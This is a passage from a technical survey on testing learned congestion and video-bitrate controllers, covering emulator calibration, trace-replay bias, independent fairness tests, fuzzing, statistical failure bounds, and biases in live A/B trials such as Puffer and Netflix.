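| 400 packets (4 times) | 500 | 350 | The link is always busy, with at least 100 milliseconds of queueing delay |

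A designer who compares a learned controller with Cubic only on the largest buffer can report a big reduction in delay. On the smallest buffer, queueing delay never exceeds 8 milliseconds, so there is little delay to remove.

Learned controllers have an advantage on links with random loss. On a 30 Mbps link with a ten-packet buffer and 1% random loss, Jay and colleagues' controller, Aurora, kept the link busy while Cubic left much of it unused. Their robustness tests also used a single sender on a single link, for two minutes each. In these tests Aurora did well far outside its training range, using nearly all the capacity of links of up to 128 Mbps after training on links of at most 6 Mbps. But Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) point out in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* that a single flow on an unchanging link soon settles at one rate and stays there. Such a test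 therefore provides no evidence about fairness and little about recovery.

### Pantheon and the gap to real paths

In *Pantheon*, Yan, Ma and colleagues (2018) measured how closely an emulator can match a real path. Their Stanford system, also called Pantheon, ran 15 controllers through a common interface every week between machines in ten countries, over wired and mobile networks. They then looked for emulator settings under which the same controllers achieved about the same throughput and delay as on a given real path.

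The emulators needed only five settings to match real paths closely: the link rate, the buffer size, the propagation delay, the random loss rate, and whether packets leave the link at regular or random intervals. With these calibrated, each controller's throughput and delay came within 17% of the real values on average, even when other traffic was present. Indigo, a neural controller trained on the calibrated emulators, also did well on real paths.

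An error of 17% can still be too large for a safety requirement. If the limit is 100 milliseconds and the emulator shows 90, an error of that size could mean 105 on the real path. The 17% is an average, so the error may be larger for some controllers or paths. It also summarises whole runs, so it does not cover brief events that the five settings cannot produce, such as a change of route. Yan and colleagues calibrated the emulators with controllers that existed at the time, and a new policy may react to a detail that did not affect those, as Aurora did to a millisecond of processing noise.

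The measurements on real paths varied widely. Over a mobile connection from Brazil to Colombia, PCC reached about 80% of the best throughput, but its delay was 20 times the lowest. Over another, between Stanford and a California data centre, PCC had the lowest delay but only 52% of the best throughput. The result from one path would not have helped an operator of the other choose a controller.

Pantheon was less suited to testing harm to existing traffic. According to *The CoCo-Beholder* (2019), a thesis that presents a competing emulator, Pantheon could not run flows of different controllers together, so testers could not use it to measure how a learned flow affects a Cubic flow beside it. The team has since stopped maintaining the code and running experiments, according to a notice on Pantheon's *The Training Ground for Internet Congestion Control Research*, so an operator now has to do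 the calibration itself. This may be easier on a private network than on the Internet, because the operator knows the paths and can measure them. According to *Internet Congestion Control Benchmarking* (2023), a tester on a public testbed cannot control the competing flows and needs a lot of data to get a meaningful average.

### When a replayed trace misleads

Replaying a recording tests the controller under conditions that really occurred, but the test is valid only if the controller would not have changed those conditions.

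Suppose a video player downloads four-second chunks over a 6 Mbps path, and each download loses 0.2 seconds at the start while the sender builds up speed. A chunk encoded at 300 kbps contains 1.2 megabits and takes 0.4 seconds to download, so the trace records a throughput of 3 Mbps. A tester then replays the trace with a policy that requests chunks encoded at 4,300 kbps. At 3 Mbps, each chunk takes 5.7 seconds to download, so with five seconds of video in the buffer, the simulated playback stalls. On the real path, the chunk would arrive in 3.1 seconds and playback would continue.

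The error can also make an aggressive policy look safer than it is. If a cautious sender made the recording, the replay repeats the loss that sender experienced, even though an aggressive policy would have caused more. A trace of the link's total capacity, like those in the tests of Canopy, largely avoids this problem because the sender's choices normally don't alter that capacity. The tester still has to run any competing senders live, since their rates depend on what the new policy does.

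*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) reports this bias in data from Puffer, a research service that streams video and randomly assigns viewers to different bitrate controllers. Random assignment gives every controller the same mix of network paths. Yet recorded throughput differed between viewers assigned to BBA and those assigned to BOLA2, so the controllers' choices must have affected it.

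Their tool, CausalSim, separates the two causes. It treats the recorded throughput as m_t = F(a_t, u_t), where a_t is the bitrate the controller chose and u_t is the hidden condition of the path, such as its bottleneck capacity. The tool learns F and estimates u_t for every step of the recording. To simulate a new controller, it keeps u_t, replaces a_t with the new choice and calculates the throughput that would have resulted. In the example above, u_t would be the 6 Mbps, and F would include the 0.2 seconds lost at the start.

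Each step of a recording shows the result of only one choice, which is not enough to determine both F and u_t. Training therefore also uses the random assignment of controllers. Random assignment gave every controller the same mix of paths, so the estimates of u_t should have the same distribution for all of them. If a second neural network can predict from the estimates which controller a viewer had, they still reflect the controller's influence, and training adjusts F and the estimates to remove it.

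Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on more than ten months of Puffer data, with over 230,000 viewing sessions, by leaving out one controller and predicting its results from the others' recordings. CausalSim's predicted stall rates were wrong by at most 28%, compared with 49–68% for a conventional replay. They also used CausalSim to retune a controller called BOLA1, then ran the new version on Puffer, where its stall rate was 0.7 times that of BBA. The conventional replay had predicted 1.34 times, so anyone who relied on it would have rejected the improvement.

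CausalSim needs data from a randomised trial, so an operator must already have tried several controllers on real users. It also assumes that the controller does not affect u_t. This is reasonable when the controller chooses one viewer's bitrate and u_t is the capacity of a link, but doubtful for a congestion controller, which makes competing senders speed up or back off. Alomar and colleagues tested the method only on video and on distributing jobs among servers. An error of up to 28% may be acceptable for choosing between two designs, but not for showing that a controller stays within a strict limit.

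### Independent tests of learned controllers

Most published results come from a controller's own designers, but a group at the University of Sussex ran several learned controllers under the same conditions. *Reinforcement Learning-based Congestion Control* (Giacomoni and Parisis, 2024) reports that the controllers filled a link quickly and withstood random loss, but also caused excessive packet loss in normal operation and shared capacity unfairly in almost every set-up. Giacomoni and Parisis attribute the unfairness to rewards that leave out fairness. Giacomoni's slides for the paper report that Orca retransmitted up to a thousand times as many packets as Cubic on small buffers.

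In 2025, Mazilu and colleagues extended this work to Sage, Astraea and PCC Vivace. They also retested Orca and included Cubic and BBRv3 for comparison. Sage learned from recordings of hand-written controllers. Astraea trained with several senders at once, using a reward that includes fairness. Vivace adjusts its rate through small trials while it runs, without a neural network. The group dropped Aurora because it had performed so poorly in their earlier tests, particularly against competing flows.

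In the basic test, two flows share an emulated 100 Mbps link with a buffer of 0.2, 1 or 4 times the bandwidth-delay product. The second flow starts when the first has finished a quarter of its run. Mazilu and colleagues compare the two flows' goodput, the rate at which useful data arrives, over the last 500 round trips, and repeat each test five times. A separate test runs a single flow while the link's capacity and round-trip time change every ten seconds. The whole study took 404 hours and covered 6,270 flows.

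| Controller | Two flows of the same kind, equal round-trip times | Against one Cubic flow | Capacity and round-trip time keep changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Less fair than Cubic at buffers of 0.2 and 1, mixed at 4 | Takes most of the capacity at 0.2, yields at 4 | Rate can collapse when the round-trip time rises |
| Sage | Mostly fair, but erratic at 0.2 | Erratic at 0.2, yields most of the capacity at 1 and 4 | Lowest goodput of all |
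| Astraea | Fair up to about 140 milliseconds, less so beyond | Yields more as the buffer grows | Less than half of what was possible |
| Vivace | Fair, but not more so than Cubic | Yields most of the capacity | Much worse than Cubic and BBR |
| Cubic | Fair, but slow to become so at 4 | Not applicable | Best |
| BBR version 3 | Fair at 0.2 and 1, very unfair at 4 | Dominates at 0.2 and 1, fairer at 4 | Slightly worse than Cubic |

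With a buffer equal to the bandwidth-delay product, one of two Orca flows consistently got more than twice the goodput of the other. If the two flows also had different round-trip times, the gap widened as that difference grew. Astraea shared the link most evenly in that comparison, so training for fairness did have an effect. But its fairness largely depended on the link resembling those it had trained on, which ran at 40 to 100 Mbps with round-trip times of 10 to 140 milliseconds. When four Astraea flows shared a link with a round-trip time of 200 milliseconds, the first to start took far more than its share. The 2025 work on contracts by Agarwal, Arun and Seshan fits this pattern, since Astraea starved some of its own flows there on a link far slower than any it had trained on.

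Orca is especially awkward for an operator to run beside Cubic, because whether it harms Cubic traffic or starves depends on the buffer size and on which flow starts first, and the sender can choose neither. With a buffer of 1 times the bandwidth-delay product and a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, the two flows settled into sharing the link fairly if Cubic started first, but Orca dominated the link if it started first. Mazilu and colleagues suggest that an Orca flow that starts second never measures the path without a queue, so it underestimates the path's capacity and sends less aggressively. With a buffer of 4 times the product, an Orca flow that started second got almost no bandwidth.

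The unfairness became more extreme when one learned flow competed with several Cubic flows over a small buffer. Orca got nearly 100 times the goodput of the average Cubic flow. If it shared a full 100 Mbps link with four Cubic flows, a ratio of 100 would leave each of them with about 1 Mbps instead of an equal share of 20 Mbps. Astraea got at least ten times the average Cubic flow's goodput in the same test, although it yields to Cubic on larger buffers. BBR got two to three times the average. An operator that already accepts BBR would be inconsistent to demand perfect fairness from a learned controller, but it could still reasonably object to a ratio of 100.

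The learned controllers did better on delay. When four flows running the same controller shared a link with a buffer at least as large as the bandwidth-delay product, Sage and Astraea used most of the capacity and added little delay, while Cubic and BBR filled much of the buffer. Orca added the most delay of the three neural controllers, even though its reward penalises delay.

The test with changing paths is the most clearly relevant to critical networks. Every ten seconds, the link got a new capacity between 1 and 100 Mbps and a new round-trip time between 20 and 200 milliseconds. Orca, Sage and Astraea all rely on the lowest round-trip time or the highest throughput measured so far. When a cable fails and traffic moves to a longer backup route, the round-trip time can jump, for example from 40 to 100 milliseconds. A sender that still uses 40 as its baseline treats the extra 60 milliseconds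 as queueing delay and slows down, even if the queue is empty. Retraining might help, since none of the three was trained on such changes.

The ranking changed under random loss. With up to 5% of packets lost at random and a constant round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, the neural controllers did slightly better than they had on the changing paths, while Cubic and BBR, which had done best on those paths, did badly. An operator whose links often lose packets but rarely change routes would therefore draw a different conclusion from this study than one with clean links and frequent rerouting.

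### How the results differ from the designers' claims

*Astraea*, the paper that introduced the controller, states that the controller ensures fast and stable convergence to fairness. Mazilu and colleagues confirmed the speed and stability, but some flows settled at unequal shares even at a round-trip time of 20 milliseconds. They found that the configuration files published by Astraea's designers turn on fair queueing at the emulated link, which may explain the difference. With fair queueing, the router itself divides the capacity, so almost any controller looks fair. Mazilu and colleagues cannot be certain that the published experiments used this setting. For an operator reading such a paper, the configuration of the bottleneck queue is as important as the results.

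Orca's designers credited its fairness to Cubic's underlying rule and to a reward that balances throughput against delay. In the Sussex tests, Orca was extremely unfair in many set-ups, so these features do not ensure fairness. Mazilu and colleagues could reproduce Sage's fair sharing with Cubic only in the one setting its designers had tested. Vivace's designers had reported better results than Cubic's on changing paths, but with round-trip times of 10 to 100 milliseconds, a range half as wide as in the new test. Most of these claims were probably accurate for the conditions tested, but those conditions were too narrow to support a general claim.

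The independent results apply only to the weights that the designers released, and a retrained Orca might behave differently. Mazilu and colleagues also wanted to include newer designs such as Jury, which aims to be fair far outside its training range. They could not obtain the code or a clear procedure for reproducing the results, so an operator has only the designers' own tests for those designs.

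### Searching for bad conditions

People chose the conditions in these tests, and they may not have thought of the ones that cause the worst failures. A program could search for those conditions instead.

*CC-Fuzz* (Ray and Seshan, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to search for traces on which a controller performs badly. A trace specifies either when the link transmits each packet or, with the link held constant, when competing packets arrive. The algorithm starts with 500 random traces, runs the controller on each in ns-3, and gives higher scores to traces on which the controller performs worse. It keeps the highest-scoring trace unchanged for the next round and makes the others by altering or combining earlier traces, favoring those with high scores.

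The search needs limits, because any controller performs badly on a link that carries nothing. CC-Fuzz fixes the total number of packets that the link transmits in a run. To generate a link trace, it repeatedly splits the time and the packets in two, keeping each part's rate between half and twice the average rate of the stretch being split. It drops this rule for stretches shorter than about 50 milliseconds, to allow the short bursts typical of wireless links. For competing traffic, it gives higher scores to traces that do the same damage with fewer packets.

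CC-Fuzz found a trace that makes BBR stall permanently. BBR keeps measurements from its last ten rounds, and it uses a count of delivered data stored with each packet to decide when a round has ended. In the trace, a timeout makes the sender retransmit some packets that have already arrived, which overwrites their stored counts. When the acknowledgements of the original packets then come in, the round ends too early. Several such rounds in a row can push the good measurements out of the record, and BBR then sends at a very low rate. A tester would be unlikely to write this scenario by hand because it requires a particular packet to be lost twice at the right moments.

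The same search also exposed a bug specific to ns-3's version of Cubic. For Reno, it rediscovered a known attack in which short bursts of traffic hit the sender each time it tries to recover. All three controllers are hand-written, but the method doesn't require that. It only has to run the controller, so the size of a neural network matters much less than it does to a verifier. Each trace from CC-Fuzz also comes with a complete run of the simulated network, which some of the solver's counterexamples lack. A policy that draws its actions at random, as Aurora does, would need a fixed random seed, because otherwise a trace that caused a failure once might not do so again.

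In 2019, Gilad and colleagues proposed training the adversary by reinforcement learning. At each step, the adversary sets the link conditions and is rewarded for the difference between the performance a sender could have achieved and what the tested controller achieved. It therefore has no incentive to simply cut off the link, since no sender could do well under those conditions. Unlike a fixed trace, the adversary can also respond to what the controller has just done.

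### Training on the hard cases

In *GENET*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) use a similar search to improve the policy. They first show that learned policies for video, congestion control and load balancing beat hand-written rules on average but did worse in a substantial fraction of the test environments. The advantage shrank as the range of environments grew, even when training and testing used the same range. An Aurora-style policy that performed well against BBR on synthetic links from its training range did much worse than BBR on recorded mobile and wired traces.

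Genet runs both the current policy and a hand-written baseline under the same network conditions, then subtracts the policy's reward from the baseline's. A large gap shows that the policy has room to improve under those conditions. Genet uses the results so far to estimate which conditions are likely to have the largest gaps, tests those next, and adds the ones with the largest measured gaps to the training. It repeats the search as the policy improves. For congestion control, the final policies earned 14–24% more reward than conventionally trained ones.

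The gap also helps an operator who does no training, because it identifies the conditions in which the new controller would be worse than the current one. But the search misses cases in which both do badly, so a weak baseline hides problems. Xia and colleagues note that a policy trained for links of up to 100 Mbps is not optimised for one of 1 Gbps, and that Genet does not guarantee robustness against an adversary. A search is also a weaker test of a policy that has trained on the cases it found, because the policy may have learned to handle what that search tends to find. The final check should use a different method, or at least a different baseline.

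### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

Researchers can replay and study a failure that a search finds, but a search that finds none is much harder to interpret. In Ray and Seshan's tests, the link carries 12 Mbps, or 1,000 packets a second, so a five-second trace consists of 5,000 transmission times. A search that tries 500 traces in each of 100 rounds covers at most 50,000 of the practically unlimited number of such traces.

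Genetic algorithms can find failures with few tests because they improve on partial successes. If one trace lowers throughput slightly, a variation of it may lower throughput more. If a failure requires an exact coincidence and there is no sign of trouble until it happens, the search has nothing to improve on and would find the failure only by luck. A search that scores traces by how much they lower throughput can also miss traces that cause long delays. No search can find a failure caused by conditions its traces leave out. CC-Fuzz, for example, does not include random packet loss, and it doesn't vary the link and the competing traffic in the same run.

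An unsuccessful search does not provide an estimate of the failure rate either, because it uses traces selected for their difficulty. Estimating how often the controller would fail in ordinary traffic requires a random sample of that traffic.

### What failure-free runs can show

Suppose an operator defines failure as, for example, a queueing delay above 100 milliseconds for more than a second, and draws test conditions at random from those on its network. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. For 10,000 runs and p = 0.0003, this chance is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher p. The value of p at which the chance is 5% is called the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and for large n it is close to 3/n.

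After 10,000 runs without a failure, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. A service with a million connections an hour could still have about 300 failures an hour. If one of the 10,000 runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 in 10,000, or about 470 failures an hour.

| Failures still possible at a million connections an hour | Failure-free runs needed | Time with 100 emulated links and 30-second runs |
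|---|---|---|
| 300 an hour | 10,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 an hour | 3 million | About 10 days |
| 1 a day | 72 million | About 250 days |

The Sussex study covered about 1,000 flows per controller, which is enough to find common faults. But even if a controller's flows had all been independent and none had failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures an hour at a million flows an hour.

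Independent runs are hard to achieve. A policy that always gives the same action for the same measurements will behave almost identically each time it runs on the same trace. If 10,000 runs replay only 22 traces, they provide little more evidence than 22 runs, for which the bound is about 13%. Failures in use may not be independent either, because all the senders run the same policy. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 could mean a few hundred failures every hour, or none for months and then every connection failing at once.

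The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 1% of an operator's real connections cross a type of router with a very small buffer, and the controller fails on half of them. If the test leaves out this type of router, it could find no failures in any number of runs while the service has 5,000 an hour. More runs would tighten the bound, but it still wouldn't cover connections through that type of router.

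An operator can reduce this risk by measuring its own paths, sorting them into groups and testing each group separately. Ten thousand successful runs on the small-buffer routers alone would limit the failure rate there to about 3 in 10,000, however rare those routers are. The total number of runs grows with the number of groups, and each bound still depends on how well the emulator reproduces that group's paths. The operator has no group to test for conditions it has never measured, so it gets no bound for them.

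## Experiments on live traffic

An emulated test leaves out conditions that the operator has never measured. A trial on live traffic includes them, roughly as often as they occur in practice. But the tester cannot control the network, and no two sessions meet exactly the same conditions, so one controller may do better only because it happened to get faster connections.

The service addresses this problem by randomly assigning a controller to each session when it begins, which engineers call an A/B test. The treatment group gets the new controller, and the comparison group keeps the old one. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of connections, apart from chance differences, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. If volunteers tried the new controller instead, they might have newer equipment than everyone else, and the comparison would partly measure the effect of that equipment.

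### Puffer

The largest public experiment of this kind is Puffer, the research service whose recordings CausalSim used. Puffer is a free website that streams live television (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020, *Learning in situ*). The researchers recruited viewers with advertisements, press coverage and payments. Viewers did not know which controller they had. In about a year, Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 registered participants.

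The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019 and compared five bitrate controllers. After removing streams shorter than four seconds and a few faulty ones, the researchers had 637,189 streams totaling 13.1 years of viewing. They measured picture quality by SSIM, which compares the compressed picture with the original and is higher for a closer match.

| Controller | How it chooses a bitrate | Time stalled | Average SSIM | Variation in SSIM |
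|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC-HM | Plans several chunks ahead, using a cautious throughput forecast | 0.12% | 16.01 dB | 0.98 dB |
| Fugu | Plans ahead, using a neural network's forecast of download times | 0.13% | 16.64 dB | 0.74 dB |
| Pensieve | A neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses directly | 0.17% | 16.26 dB | 1.05 dB |
| BBA | A simple rule based on the seconds of video in the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 dB | 1.11 dB |
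| MPC-HM | Plans ahead, using an average of the last five throughput measurements | 0.22% | 16.61 dB | 0.79 dB |

Pensieve did not clearly beat BBA, the simplest of the five. Its picture quality was lower, and although it stalled less, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Only Fugu did better than BBA on both measures.

Stalls are so rare that comparing how much controllers stall takes a great deal of data. Only 4% of the streams stalled. Viewers watched about 2.5 years of video with Pensieve, which stalled for 0.17% of that time, or roughly 37 hours. One player freezing for four hours would add more than a tenth to that total. Even with at least 2.5 years of viewing for each controller, the 95% confidence intervals on the stall figures were between ±13% and ±21%. Yan and colleagues calculate that one year per controller would not have been enough to distinguish a 20%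 improvement in stalling from noise. At Puffer's load of about 60 simultaneous streams, collecting a year of viewing for each of five controllers takes about a month. Three earlier papers claimed improvements of 3.2% to 25% based on recorded traces or on real-world tests lasting hours or days.

The comparison was not entirely fair to Pensieve. It optimized for high bitrate, while the other four optimized for high SSIM and were given the SSIM of every version of upcoming chunks. Its original training traces also differed from Puffer's connections. However, a version retrained on throughput recorded at Puffer gave broadly similar results.

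The ranking also depended on whether the test used emulated or real network paths. Pensieve stalled the least in an emulated version of the experiment. Fugu performed very poorly for real viewers when its neural network had been trained in the emulator.

### Limiting what the neural network decides

Unlike Pensieve, Fugu uses its neural network only to forecast how long a chunk of a given size will take to download, and a conventional planning program chooses the bitrate. The network is trained by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. It learns from completed downloads, whose true durations are known, so it doesn't need a simulator that reacts to its choices.

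The forecast gives a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time. The planner scores a chunk by its SSIM, minus the change in SSIM since the previous chunk, minus 100 for each second of stalling. Suppose the buffer holds six seconds of video, and a chunk has a 90% chance of arriving in three seconds and a 10% chance of taking eight. The expected stall is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 seconds, which lowers the score by 20 points, more than any likely gain in picture quality would add. A forecast that gave only the most probable time, three seconds, would predict no stall. When the researchers tried such a version on Puffer, it stalled five times as much.

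This division of labour also makes the learned part easier to supervise. An operator can compare each forecast with the actual download time seconds later and see when the forecasts have become unreliable. Pensieve's choices are harder to check because nobody can observe what would have happened with another bitrate.

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu's neural network every day, but versions up to 11 months old did just as well. They don't know whether this would hold on a service whose users change more. If it does, an operator could keep one set of weights for months and repeat a proof less often.

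### Facebook's trial

Hongzi Mao, who had led the work on Pensieve, then tested a related design at Facebook. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a week-long worldwide trial of more than 30 million sessions on the company's video website. The new controller raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4% compared with Facebook's existing hand-written controller. On connections slower than 500 kilobits per second, it raised the bitrate by 5.9% and reduced stalls by 2.4%.

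The gain in bitrate is convincing because it appeared on every day of the week. The overall reduction in stalls is not convincing, and Yan's group considers it within the statistical noise despite the size of the trial. Mao's group points out that most people watching on the website had good desktop or laptop connections, which left little to improve, and that even a fraction of a percent matters on a service of Facebook's size.

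The controller that ran on users was not a neural network. The team trained one in a simulator, using more than 100,000 recorded sessions, and noticed that its decisions followed nearly straight lines. They therefore fitted a formula to it,

intended bitrate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × seconds in the buffer + c,

and deployed only that. The player takes the highest available bitrate below the result. In simulation, the formula had 0.8% more stalling than the neural network on average, and 8.9% more at the 95th percentile, so the loss was much greater in the bad cases than in the typical ones.

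In exchange, engineers could read the whole policy. To prove that a higher bandwidth forecast never lowers the bitrate, they only need to check that *a* is not negative. Checking the same property for Pensieve took diffRL many queries. The trial is therefore better evidence for distillation than for deploying neural networks. Reinforcement learning was still useful, because a linear policy trained directly did worse than the existing controller. But Mao and colleagues concede that for such a simple formula, tuning the three numbers by other methods is currently more practical.

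### Video calls and learning from logs

Video calls are harder to control than recorded video because the player cannot build up a long buffer. The sender must choose a new target bitrate many times a second. Google Congestion Control (GCC), a widely used hand-written controller, does this with fixed rules, such as raising the target by 5% when loss is below 2%.

Several research groups have trained replacements by reinforcement learning during real calls. The untrained policy has to try both good and bad bitrates to learn which is which, and the people on the call experience both. *Mowgli* (Agarwal, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on calls in a laboratory. (This is Neil Agarwal, not the Anup Agarwal who worked on contracts.) While a policy was training, 62% of the calls had a lower average bitrate than they would have had with GCC, and 43% had more freezing. The largest bitrate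 loss was 1.9 Mbps, while an average call used about 1 Mbps. This happened even though the system switched back to GCC whenever it detected that the policy was overloading the link.

Mowgli avoids these experiments by learning from the logs that GCC has already produced. These logs contain good decisions, but GCC usually makes them too late. In one recorded call, it took 3 seconds to slow down after the capacity fell, and in another, it took 40 seconds to speed up after the capacity rose. To estimate the benefit of better timing, the researchers gave an idealised controller full knowledge of the network but allowed it only the bitrates that GCC had used in the same call. This controller raised the average bitrate by 19% and cut freezing by 80%.

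Logs contain no outcomes for decisions that GCC never made. Mowgli trains one neural network, the critic, to estimate the long-term reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and a second to choose the action with the highest estimate. The critic's errors are a serious problem because training pushes the second network toward actions that the critic overestimates. Suppose that in some state GCC always chose 1 Mbps, which the critic correctly values at 5, and that the critic wrongly values an untried 4 Mbps at 9. The second network would choose 4 Mbps, and no call during training would reveal the mistake.

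To counter this, Mowgli adds a penalty to the critic's training error:

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions).

Minimizing the penalty lowers the critic's estimates for actions that the policy tends to choose but the logs lack, and raises its estimates for actions in the logs. If α is too large, the policy only imitates GCC, and if it is too small, the errors return. Without the penalty, freezing at the 90th percentile rose more than twelvefold. The critic also estimates a range of possible rewards instead of a single average, because the same action can have different results when the network changes.

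On emulated links, Mowgli's average bitrate was 15–39% higher than GCC's, with 60–100% less freezing. In tests on real mobile networks in four US cities, its bitrate was 17.7% higher on rapidly changing connections, with about the same amount of freezing. The team had no access to a commercial calling service, so it collected the logs and ran the tests on its own equipment, using calls that carried one-way video and no sound.

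Learning from logs removes the risk to users during training, but the finished policy will choose some actions in states where GCC never chose them. The first real calls will test whether the critic judged those actions correctly. The policy also learns nothing about network conditions that never appear in the logs.

### When the two groups share a link

Random assignment ensures a fair comparison only if the treatment group doesn't affect the comparison group. Flows that share a bottleneck affect each other, so a controller can look good only because it takes capacity from the flows it is compared with.

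Suppose ten flows share the 30 Mbps example link, and a flow with the new controller always takes three times as much bandwidth as one with the old controller.

| Flows with the new controller | Each new flow gets | Each old flow gets | Advantage the test reports | Change for old flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.0 Mbps | – | – |
| 1 | 7.5 Mbps | 2.5 Mbps | 3 times | −17% |
| 5 | 4.5 Mbps | 1.5 Mbps | 3 times | −50% |
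| 9 | 3.2 Mbps | 1.1 Mbps | 3 times | −64% |
| 10 | 3.0 Mbps | – | – | – |

When all ten flows use the new controller, each gets 3 Mbps, the same as before, even though every test shows the controller tripling throughput. More data would not correct this error, because the tests precisely measure a different quantity, the controller's effect when only some flows use it.

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) defines the quantities involved. Let T(p) and C(p) be the average results of the treatment and comparison groups when a share p of the traffic uses the new controller. An A/B test measures T(p) − C(p), which is 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 Mbps when one flow in ten uses the new controller. An operator deciding whether to deploy the controller needs the total effect, T(1) − C(0), which is 3 − 3 = 0 Mbps. The harm to existing traffic is the spillover, C(p) −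 C(0), here −0.5 Mbps. An ordinary A/B test cannot measure spillover because it has no group unaffected by the new controller.

They demonstrated the problem in a laboratory with ten flows on a 10-gigabit link. Throughput was the same whether all ten flows used BBR or all ten used Cubic. But when nine flows used one algorithm and the tenth used the other, the tenth flow's algorithm appeared far better, whichever it was. An engineer who tested either algorithm on one flow could therefore have wrongly concluded that it was better than the one already in use.

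The error can also hide an improvement. Pacing, which spreads packets evenly over time instead of sending them in bursts, appeared to halve throughput without reducing retransmissions in every mixed test. When all flows used it, throughput was unchanged and retransmissions fell sharply.

A/B tests are likely to overrate some learned controllers and underrate others. Orca crowded out Cubic on small buffers in the Sussex tests, so it would look very successful in an A/B test on a network with small buffers. Sage, which yields to Cubic on larger buffers, might fail a small trial even though it does well when every flow uses it.

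### The Netflix experiment

Spang's group then looked for the same bias on a commercial service. In 2020, Netflix capped its video bitrates to relieve networks during the pandemic, and congestion fell. But an A/B test of the cap suggested that it slightly reduced throughput and increased delay.

To find out why, the researchers used two 100-gigabit links between Netflix and the same Internet provider. Both links carried very similar traffic and became congested every evening. For five days, they capped 95% of the sessions on one link and 5% on the other, about 14 million sessions in all. They could then compare capped and uncapped sessions on each link, as an ordinary A/B test does, and estimate the total effect by comparing the mostly capped link with the mostly uncapped one.

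| Measure | Ordinary A/B tests | Comparison between links |
|---|---|---|
| Average throughput | About 5% lower | 12% higher |
| Lowest round-trip time in a session | 5% and 12% higher | 24% lower |
| Delay before a video starts | No significant reduction | 10% lower |

The A/B tests got the direction of the first two effects wrong. Capping videos freed capacity on the link, but uncapped videos on the same link benefited just as much, so comparing the two groups did not show the improvement. Uncapped sessions on the mostly capped link had 16% higher throughput than those on the other link.

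The A/B tests did estimate the cap's effect on video bitrate, a reduction of about a third, reasonably well, because the cap acts directly on each session regardless of what other sessions do. The result for stalls is less certain because the two links differed somewhat before the experiment, with about 20% more sessions stalling on one of them. The experiment tested a fixed cap, not a learned controller, but any controller that changes how much traffic enters a congested link can bias A/B tests in the same way.

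Interference probably affected Puffer's results less. Puffer served about 60 streams at a time, spread over many homes, so two viewers would seldom have shared a bottleneck. This is less certain for Facebook's trial, in which many sessions may have shared congested links. Spang and colleagues do not know how much interference affected earlier published tests of bitrate controllers.

### Better designs for a shared network

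Few operators have two nearly identical congested links. Even Netflix, with thousands of links, found only one suitable pair. Spang's group therefore proposes two designs that need only one network.

An event study compares the whole network before and after a change. An operator that increases a controller's share of traffic step by step already collects the necessary data. If the new controller's advantage changes as its share grows, or if the old controller's flows start to do better or worse, the two controllers' flows are interfering with each other. The method's weakness is that other things change over time too. An event study reconstructed from the Netflix data gave a biased estimate of throughput, probably because people watch differently at weekends.

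The other design is a switchback, in which the operator repeatedly switches nearly all the traffic in one network between the old controller and the new one, in random order. The researchers suggest starting with day-long periods and giving each period's main controller 90–99% of the traffic, so that the operator can use the remaining flows to measure the spillover. A switchback reconstructed from the Netflix data gave results close to those from the paired links, but with wider confidence intervals, partly because it used only half the data.

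Long sessions can distort a switchback experiment by carrying the effects of one period into the next. Longer periods reduce this problem, but each period counts as roughly one observation, so the experiment takes more time. With one-day periods, a two-week experiment provides only about 14 observations, even if it includes millions of sessions.

Both designs put far more traffic at risk than a small A/B test does. To measure the effect of full deployment accurately, an operator has to come close to full deployment in at least one part of the network. If a learned controller might have a dangerous fault, the small test has to come first, even though its estimate of the benefit may be wrong. A switchback on a single well-chosen network can then measure the effect of full deployment more accurately.

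### The public record of production use

Published accounts of "deployed" learned controllers cover very different things. The table separates reinforcement learning from other methods and shows what actually ran.

| Controller | Learning method | What ran | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's bitrate controller | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | A three-number formula fitted to the neural network | One-week trial on a commercial service |
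| Pensieve on Puffer | Reinforcement learning in a simulator | The neural network | Trial on a research service |
| Fugu on Puffer | Supervised learning from real downloads | A neural forecast and a conventional planner | Trial on a research service |
| R3Net, OnRL and Loki | Reinforcement learning during calls | Neural networks that were still training | Training on production calls, according to Agarwal and colleagues |
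| Mowgli | Reinforcement learning from logs | The neural network | Researchers' test calls |

Of these works, only the Facebook paper contains an operator's own account of a trial on its commercial service. The account covers one week and does not describe permanent adoption. Agarwal and colleagues wrote in 2024 that learned controllers had seen minimal adoption for video calls. They say operators of large services told them the main obstacle was the harm to calls during training.

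None of these works documents a learned rate controller in full commercial service in 2025 or 2026, but an operator may have adopted one since they were published, or may run one without publishing anything about it. If a supplier describes a controller as proven in production, an operator should ask what share of traffic it carried, for how long, and whether the neural network itself made the decisions.

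### Rare failures

A live trial can miss a rare failure even when it occurs during the trial. Suppose a controller freezes one session in 10,000 from beginning to end and otherwise performs as well as Pensieve did on Puffer. If all sessions are equally long, this raises the share of time stalled from 0.17% to 0.18%. The confidence interval on the 0.17% figure was at least ±0.02 percentage points, so the increase would be indistinguishable from noise. On a service with a million sessions an hour, the controller would freeze 100 sessions every hour.

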